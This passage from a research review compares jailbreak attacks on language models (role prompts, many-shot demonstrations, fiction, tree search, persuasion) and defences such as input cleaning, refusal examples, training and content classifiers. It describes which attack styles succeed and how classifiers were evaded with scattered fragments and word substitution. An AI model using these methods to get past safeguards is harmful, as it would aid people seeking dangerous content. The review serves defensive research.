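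On GPT-4, the in-context attack with 20 demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time. TAP, which explores a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches, reached 43%, and PAIR reached 39%. This comparison has no AutoDAN result for GPT-4.

The HarmBench results also suggest that the in-context attack remains mostly effective on a broader set of requests. Its demonstrations and test requests had both come from AdvBench, in which the HarmBench team counted only 58 distinct behaviours. When Wei and colleagues switched to HarmBench's requests, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 81% to 65%. GPT-4 also complied with 11% of the HarmBench requests with no attack, compared with none of the AdvBench ones, so the attack added 54 percentage points instead of 81.

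### A test that came out the other way

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared attacks under three judges, testing nested fiction and 20 demonstrations on the same requests and the same three small models. Under the model judge, fiction succeeded more than twice as often as the demonstrations. Under the trained classifier, fiction had no successes and the demonstrations had two, so which attack works better depends on which judge is right.

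The demonstrations worked almost only on Vicuna. Fiction had 56 successes under the model judge, but Vicuna received only 50 requests, so at least six successes must have come from Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The age of the models can't explain why this test disagrees with HarmBench. Wei and colleagues reached 50% on Llama-2-7B with ten demonstrations, while Nguyen and colleagues had almost no success on the same model with 20. The two teams used different demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of demonstrations matters a great deal on this model. Fiction also differs somewhat from a role, though a nested story gives the model characters to speak for.

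A fair comparison would need several role prompts and several sets of demonstrations, because one poor choice of either can reverse the result. Until someone runs such a comparison, there is no good answer to which method is stronger in general.

### Eight open-weight models in 2026

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023. The broadest source on newer models is the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, for which Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, choosing the most downloaded from each vendor in two size classes. The smaller models were Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

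The researchers used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. To find them, they sent about 12,000 practice prompts to 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They then ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, and two reviewers picked the final set from the top of the ranking. The set therefore contains requests that most models handle well but some don't, so it doesn't show how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

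The researchers gave each system every request in plain form and in jailbroken forms, one prompt at a time. They ran 12 attacks but reported results for 11, because their evaluator couldn't score the other properly. They kept the attacks' identities secret so that developers couldn't train against them.

The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = (safe responses to plain requests) − (safe responses under attack)

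Under attack, unsafe responses across all eight systems rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. A system with a gap of zero is no worse under attack, but it isn't necessarily safe, because a system that answers every harmful request also has a gap of zero.

Role-play and template attacks were the most effective category, with 35.7% unsafe responses. Attacks that place the request inside a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text all produced between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. Maple and colleagues published no separate figure for demonstrations, so their benchmark doesn't show whether roles or examples work better.

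The scoring rules may favour role play. The evaluator rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again on whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, so a model playing a villain who endorses a crime can count as unsafe without providing anything useful. The standard is reasonable for a company worried about what its chatbot says in public, but it makes the 35.7% an unreliable measure of how much useful harmful content role play produces.

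### Systems that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbroken requests than to plain ones, so their gaps were negative. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points. The three smaller systems averaged about 21 points and the overall average was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the negative gaps. A system might fail to decode or follow a disguised request and so respond harmlessly by accident. The evaluator might fail to understand a disguised answer. Or the system might recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse because of it, as some earlier models did with role play. The published results don't show which explanations are correct. Failure to decode seems an unlikely reason for a system to resist a role prompt, which is ordinary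 prose, but checking this would require the results for each system and attack, which the researchers withheld.

These results don't show that larger models resist jailbreaks better, because the smaller systems also come from different vendors and, in some cases, earlier generations. HarmBench (2024) compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found that success rates hardly depended on size but varied a great deal between families. It concluded that training data and methods matter more than size.

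Maple and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B, from the smaller class, but they had also used it to help choose the strongest version of each attack. One attack also used it to write its prompts. They noticed the overlap only after running the tests, and acknowledge that it may have inflated Qwen's gap.

The gaps also varied by hazard. For violent crime, the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests was the lowest, at 1.56%, and it rose the most under attack, by 15.11 points. The rate for indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85%, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Each plain-request rate comes from 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), so 1.56% means three unsafe responses. An attack has more room to raise the unsafe rate for hazards that models already refuse reliably than for those with a high starting rate.

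### The evaluator's errors

A group of language models scored the MLCommons responses. The researchers checked the scores against 859 responses labelled by people, covering 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems. Nine people labelled 40 of these responses and agreed well on the final verdict, and one person labelled the rest.

The evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues say these error rates are above their target, and that they chose this evaluator partly because it rarely misses harmful responses.

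The second figure can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, it would have rated at least 37.9% of responses unsafe even if every one had been safe, but it rated only 11.08% unsafe for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The labelled responses must have been much harder to judge than typical benchmark responses, unless the published figure is described incorrectly. Either way, the error rates can't be used to correct the results.

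The researchers say responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the evaluator wrongly flags safe responses more often in the attacked group, its errors account for some of the 7.57-point resilience gap. Error rates that differ between attacks could also affect the gap between role play and encodings, though that gap is harder to dismiss because it is so large.

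### Recent Claude models under automated attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study was independent of Anthropic. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open-weight model with its refusals removed generated the attacks.

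The comparison covered four families of attack. Tree search (TAP) and repeated rewriting (PAIR) both adapt to the target's replies. The persuasion attack rewrites each request once, without feedback, using appeals such as authority, role play and hypothetical situations. The static family alters requests in six fixed ways: adding a DAN-style role, adding a few examples of compliance, encoding the request, putting it in a cipher, splitting it into pieces, and framing it as an encyclopedia article.

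During each attack, a quick automatic scorer flagged possible successes. Five language models from five companies judged the flagged responses, and Franco counted a response as a success only if at least four of them classified it as harmful. The success rate is confirmed successes divided by attempts. For tree search and persuasion, an attempt is one request, however many prompts the search tries. For the static family, it is one request altered in one of the six ways, which gives 46,956 attempts per model.

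Tree search succeeded on 8.52% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.02% to Fable 5 and 8.75% to Fable 5.1. The static family succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco didn't run it on Fable 5.1. Repeated rewriting succeeded 7.66% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 4.70% on Fable 5, but it covered only some subject areas, which differed between the two models.

The static result comes closest to testing both fixed role prompts and compliance demonstrations on recent commercial models. Franco doesn't report the six alterations separately, but the whole static family had 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if the DAN-style role alone or the examples alone had produced all of them, that attack would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5. The static family used only a few examples, so the result doesn't cover many-shot jailbreaking.

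Roles can still work. In the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 that Franco describes, the rewritten request often included a respectable setting, such as security training or authorised testing, and the model accepted it. The attacking model chooses the role and scenario to suit the request. Persona modulation differed from DAN in a similar way in 2023, by fitting the persona to the request.

### Why the newest model did worst

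Tree search and persuasion, the only attacks tested on all three models, had a combined success rate of 5.76% on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Most of the increase in Fable 5.1, the newest model, came from persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63%. A single rewrite with no feedback worked almost as well on Fable 5.1 as a full tree search.

The models also differed in how often they replied. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 43.9% of these attempts, compared with 23.6% for Fable 5.1 and 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.13% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.74% on Fable 5 and 12.07% on Fable 5.1, so much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not answering. With persuasion, success rates among answered attempts still differed widely, at 3.07% on Opus 4.8, 0.69% on Fable 5 and 9.50% on Fable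 5.1.

Franco treats an empty response as a refusal by the model, but it could also come from a filter outside the model, like those in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. An attacker gets nothing either way, but a developer would want to know whether the model or a filter blocked the response.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which could have raised the success rate even if the target was no less resistant. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole difference because a better attacker would have affected all attacks about equally, and says that the gap between the Fable models disappears for tree search when only answered attempts count. The study's table still shows a gap of 9.74% against 12.07%, which weakens the argument. Even so, the persuasion gap is far larger. For child-safety requests, the gap also reversed, with tree search succeeding less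 often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

The tree search on Fable 5.1 also used a different scorer, the attacking model itself. The five judges confirmed 93.8% of the responses it flagged, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. A scorer that flags only clear cases probably misses more of the less clear ones, which then never reach the judges, so the tree-search rate for Fable 5.1 may be too low relative to the rest.

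The ranking also depends on how many of the panel's five votes are required. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. With all five votes required, the combined rates fall to 0.82% for Fable 5, 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged responses, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%.

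Franco read a small sample of the unanimous verdicts but hasn't checked the rates by hand at scale. About a fifth of the confirmed responses in the sample opened with something like a refusal but then gave the requested information, so phrase matching would have missed them.

Average attack success rates hide large differences between subjects. For tree search and persuasion combined, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded for 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware, while almost none succeeded on Fable 5.1. But attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide for a company whose users mostly ask about one subject.

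### Results side by side

The table collects the closest comparisons. Rows are directly comparable only if they share the same target, request set and judge, and the many-shot row probably used a stricter judge.

| Attack | Target | Year | Request set | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, 128 demonstrations | Claude 2.0 | 2024 | HarmBench, 200 standard requests | GPT-4 | 31% |
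| Human-written templates, similar to DAN | Claude 2.0 | 2024 | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 0% |
| In-context attack, 10 demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | 2024 | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 50% |
| AutoDAN, evolved from handcrafted prompts | Llama-2-7B | 2024 | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 1% |
| In-context attack, 20 demonstrations | Three small open-weight models | 2026 | 50 requests | Qwen3-30B | 15.3% |
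| Nested fiction | Three small open-weight models | 2026 | 50 requests | Qwen3-30B | 37.3% |
| Role play and templates | Eight open-weight models | 2026 | MLCommons, 264 requests | Group of language models | 35.7% |
| Six fixed alterations, including a role and examples | Opus 4.8; Fable 5 | 2026 | 7,826 requests | Four of five language models | 0.17%; 0.04% |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | Opus 4.8; Fable 5; Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 7,826 requests | Four of five language models | 3.00%; 0.42%; 7.63% |
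| Tree search | Opus 4.8; Fable 5; Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 7,826 requests | Four of five language models | 8.52%; 5.02%; 8.75% |

The rates of 35.7% for role play on open-weight models and below 0.2% for the fixed alterations on Claude aren't directly comparable, because the two studies differ in almost every respect. MLCommons chose requests that at least two systems had already answered unsafely, tuned each attack for the highest success, and counted endorsement of harm as unsafe. Franco used a strict panel and public techniques without tuning. The Claude models may well also be more resistant, but the data can't show by how much.

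### Cost, access and detection

Success rates leave out what an attack demands of the person using it, and here the two families differ more clearly.

**Effort.** Anyone can easily copy a shared role prompt, but the prompts that are easy to find are also the ones developers have trained against. A persona written for one subject takes more work unless a capable model writes it. Demonstrations require harmful answers, which Wei and colleagues got by running an optimised attack on Vicuna, but an attacker can then reuse them with one query per request. Adaptive search needs a second model and several queries, but Franco found that about half of the successful tree searches on the Fable models succeeded at the first step.

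**Access.** A role prompt works in an ordinary chat window, whereas the standard many-shot attack needs an API, as Anil and colleagues point out.

Each many-shot attempt is much more expensive than one using a role prompt, because 128 demonstrations take roughly 35,000 tokens, while a typical DAN prompt took a few hundred.

**Transfer between models.** Demonstrations have transferred more reliably than personas on older models. The in-context attack succeeded between 50% and 77% of the time on all seven models in the HarmBench comparison, but demonstrations failed on Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B in 2026. The same persona can help an attack on one model and hinder it on another.

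Demonstrations can pass a filter that looks for gibberish, but they give a content filter plenty of harmful text to detect, since each one contains a harmful request and a harmful answer. A role prompt may contain only one harmful request, or no openly harmful request if the harm comes from the character the model is asked to play, and the rest can look like innocent role play.

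## What protects a model against these attacks, and at what cost?

A developer can clean a prompt before the model reads it, add protective text to it, train the model to resist, or run a separate classifier on the input and output. These defenses can be combined, but most tests cover only one or two.

### Cleaning the input

An attacker can make invented exchanges look like earlier turns by typing a chat model's turn markers into a single message. A company that hosts the model can delete these markers from users' messages, which forces attackers to make up their own labels.

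Ackerman and Panickssery tested this in 2025 on Llama-3.1-8B. They used either the real markers or invented labels to attack the original model and a version they had trained to resist. Each prompt contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table gives the share of appropriate replies, averaged over the two judges.

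| Questions | Original model, real markers | Original model, invented labels | Trained model, real markers | Trained model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cleaning alone, without any training, stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful questions, but not on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that cleaning worked partly because the model was small and may have struggled to work out which invented label stood for the assistant. Claude 2.0 coped well with changed labels, and they made the insult attack slightly more effective, so cleaning may protect stronger models less.

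Filtering turn markers out of user input doesn't stop API customers, who can write the assistant's turns themselves, or role prompts, which need no markers. Kim and colleagues found that repetitive examples or random filler could also weaken refusals in long prompts, so developers can't rely on searching the input for harmful demonstrations.

### Adding refusals or a warning to the prompt

Wei and colleagues proposed a defence that reverses their own attack. In the in-context defence, the developer places one or two examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's message. These are the attack success rates when they used it against the in-context attack on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model:

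| Refusing examples | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The defence works against a single harmful example, but an attacker can overcome it by adding more. The results roughly fit the idea that each refusing example cancels one harmful example. Two refusals against ten harmful examples would then leave the effect of eight, or about 70% based on the undefended results, and two against five would leave the effect of three, or about 27%. The measured rates were 56% and 36%, respectively.

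Two examples of refusal often worked better against other attacks of the time. The success rate of optimised triggers transferred from other models fell from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama-2-7B. The rate for PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites the request, fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. AutoDAN, the most similar of these attacks to a role prompt, could tune its wording with the defence in place. Its success rate fell from 91% to 81% on Vicuna, from 54% to 27% on Llama-2-7B and from 55% to 23% on Qwen-7B.

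The examples increased running time by at most 2%, and scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. Wei and colleagues say the defence doesn't cause the false refusals that filters do. But the two benchmarks test language understanding and conversation rather than harmless requests that look dangerous, so they would probably miss most false refusals.

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tried the same defence against many-shot jailbreaking. Placing 20 refusals written by Claude 2.0 before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations reduced the attack's success rate on that model only from 61% to 54%. Replacing the refusals with a warning before the demonstrations and a short reminder after the final question reduced it to 2%. The paper's main text attributes these figures to requests about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm. The two defences showed a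 similar pattern against shorter attacks.

The 20 refusals were outnumbered ten to one, and Anil and colleagues point out that a defence is impractical if it has to grow with the attack. The refusals were also as far as possible from the final request, whereas the reminder came right before the model's answer. Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations have the most effect just before the request, and the same may be true of protective text. Wei and colleagues mention the option of putting the refusals after the conversation.

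The 2% figure is promising, but it comes from one model and from attacks that weren't designed to counter the warning. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary use to future work. A model that refused every long prompt would also score well on this test.

### Telling a model not to adopt a bad persona

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three defences against the playful personas they had evolved to suppress refusals. The first added an instruction at the start of the system prompt saying that the assistant would not easily adopt a bad persona and knew right from wrong. The second had GPT-4o reword the persona, and the third used a published prompt template that puts safety first. The table gives the refusal rates.

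| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 99.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Instruction against bad personas | 5.0% | 48.5% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Reworded persona | 30.2% | 26.7% | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| Safety-first template | 18.5% | 16.2% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

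None of the defences brought refusals back to even half their normal level. The instruction against bad personas worked best on GPT-4o with AdvBench requests but did almost nothing on GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that these playful personas don't look bad, so the instruction may not seem to apply to them.

Rewording had a more even effect, perhaps because the genetic algorithm had tuned the exact wording of each persona. Rewording may not help against ordinary personas, since jailbreaks succeeded more often on average when Park and colleagues paraphrased their personality prompts.

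These figures measure refusals, not harm, and the personas rarely led to harmful answers unless combined with another attack. A more useful test would combine the persona with the persuasion attack, but Zhang and colleagues tested the defences against the persona alone.

### Can training stop the attack?

Researchers disagree about whether training can stop many-shot jailbreaking or only make it harder. Raising the power law's intercept only makes the attacker use more demonstrations, while lowering its exponent to zero would make extra demonstrations useless.

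Anil and colleagues found that ordinary supervised and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not lower the exponent. They then used both methods to train models on the attack itself, and neither lowered the exponent for harmful answers. The supervised training data combined harmful and harmless questions and answers in every possible way, with 1 to 10 demonstrations, and always ended with a harmless reply. For reinforcement learning, they trained an early version of Claude Instant, replacing the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks of up to 10 demonstrations.

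Ackerman and Panickssery reported the opposite a year later. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including attacks that ended in a proper reply, ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. They fitted straight lines to the results on logarithmic scales, where a negative slope means that harmful answers become more likely as demonstrations accumulate. For insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to +0.001. It also became slightly positive for two of the three sets of harmful questions, but was still negative for the first, at −0.011. The trained model gave appropriate replies at least 96% of the time, as the table on input cleaning shows.

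| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude models, including an early Claude Instant | Llama-3.1-8B, already safety-trained |
| Training method | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Supervised learning |
| Demonstrations in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 49 for harmful questions, 8 to 65 for insults |
| Demonstrations in tests | Up to about 30 | Up to 48 |
| Effect on the curve | Higher intercept, same exponent | Flat or nearly flat slope |

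Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the training data. Half of their attack examples used invented labels instead of the real markers, and they say a model trained without such examples does not generalise beyond its training set.

The number of demonstrations may matter as much. Anil and colleagues tested their models with about three times as many demonstrations as they had used in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within their training range. Ackerman and Panickssery's method may therefore have taught the model to resist attacks of the lengths used in training without stopping it from learning from longer ones. The original attacks used up to 256 demonstrations, more than five times as many as Ackerman and Panickssery could fit into their prompts.

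The models also differ. The small Llama model probably learns more slowly from examples than a larger one would, and Meta had already trained it against long-context attacks. The curve fitting could also explain part of the disagreement. The power law includes a floor, the constant K, but a straight line doesn't, so a higher floor could look like a flatter slope, though either would protect the model.

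Up to 128 demonstrations barely affected GPT-OSS-20B in Dai and Patel's tests, so strong resistance is possible, though the tests don't show which part of its training produced it. Training on one kind of prompt can also fail to protect against another, as Kim and colleagues found when long prompts full of harmless exchanges weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried two other approaches. They added vectors to the hidden states to mark whether text came from the user or the assistant, but the vectors either had no effect or also disrupted normal learning from examples. They also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful replies, hoping it would learn to tell them apart from its own. This flattened the curves very well, but they abandoned this method because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

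### Classifiers that read the answer

Role prompts and examples of harmful compliance both act on the model that writes the answer. A separate classifier that receives only the answer doesn't have the persona or the invented exchanges in its input, so they can't draw it into a role or give it a pattern to continue. Whatever the attack, a useful harmful answer has to contain the harmful information, so the classifier can check for that. An attacker must then disguise the answer as well as obtain it.

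Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Language models then wrote training examples based on the list, along with translated, paraphrased and jailbroken versions.

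One classifier checks the user's input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues say the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking, among other attacks. The input classifier mainly guards against attempts to get around the output classifier, for instance by agreeing on a code with the model.

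Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier defense and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every question in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

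That early version also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it had not seen in training. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the early version, so they don't show how well the later one resists determined people.

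### Reading the question and answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request through innocent text, or have the model replace sensitive words with harmless ones. The second kind of answer might not be understandable without the question, which the output classifier didn't have.

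These disguises usually make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find disguises that worsen the answers less.

One defense is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. A later version reduces computation by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Paid testers attacked each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

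| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Cost relative to exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | About 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | About 0.19 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older system, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions at half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did the same with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

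A classifier that reads the question is less insulated from these attacks than one that reads only the output, because it sees the persona and the demonstrations. Long prompts could also be a problem, since *LongGuard* found that classifiers missed much more unsafe content as the amount of harmless text around it grew. The tests don't report separate results for role prompts or demonstrations.

The final system adds a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the guarded model's own hidden states as it writes. In its basic form, the probability that an exchange is harmful, judged at token t, is

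p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state at that token, w and b are learned numbers, and σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Since the model has already computed h, the probe costs almost nothing. To prevent one odd token from triggering an alarm, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over a run of consecutive tokens. With invented scores of −3, −3, 6 and −3, the third token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average of −0.75 gives 32%.

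The probe should work fairly well against role prompts, though nobody has tested this. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role prompts weaken a model's internal signal of harm at the start of the answer but leave it strong at the request. A check made only at the start of the answer might therefore miss the attack, but the probe keeps scoring as the answer develops.

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a separate classifier together judge the exchanges it flags. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 system still applied, the new overhead would be roughly 1%, though the systems guard different models. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges without blocking any.

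Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Partial or less detailed answers could still have got through. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with automated tools and considerable effort. The optimised trigger that Zhu and colleagues tested also usually got past Anthropic's filters.

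The classifiers in these tests cover only weapons of mass destruction, not subjects such as xenophobia and disinformation, on which persona modulation worked best in 2023. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the classifiers out.

### What ordinary users lose

Defences that react to the style of a prompt tend to make models refuse harmless requests in the same style, as Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 did in 2023. Harmless requests for fiction are especially at risk, because so many jailbreaks resemble ordinary prompts about games and stories. The instruction against bad personas might also stop a model from playing a novelist's villain, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on harmless requests. Editing hidden states to restore refusals made Llama and Gemma refuse many more harmless requests too.

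Classifiers that judge content can ignore style, and Anthropic's have become less intrusive. They now flag about 500 exchanges in a million (0.05%), compared with about 3,800 extra refusals per million at the 2025 rate. Some of the flagged exchanges are presumably real attacks, so the number of mistakes is lower. The rates may be low partly because few novels contain usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Many novels do contain threats, fraud and bigotry, so a classifier for those subjects would probably interrupt much more legitimate fiction.

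Training a model against these attacks doesn't have to make it refuse more harmless requests. Ackerman and Panickssery gave their models 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. The trained model wrongly refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original, and refused the harmful ones at least as often. It was also just as good at learning a new task, labeling ones and zeros as odd or even, from up to 64 examples. This last result is reassuring but narrow, because the training included number puzzles to preserve this ability.

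The trained model did worse than the original in long, friendly conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their replies to ordinary chatbot prompts, preferring the original's 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. GPT-4 gave similar results. The trained model wrote less explanation and fewer lists. The researchers think more varied harmless training examples would reduce the difference.

Anil and colleagues found that after they trained models against many-shot attacks, examples of good answers in the prompt no longer made good answers more likely. This may only mean that the models already gave good answers without examples. Even so, a developer who trains a model to ignore bad examples should check that it still follows a customer's good ones.
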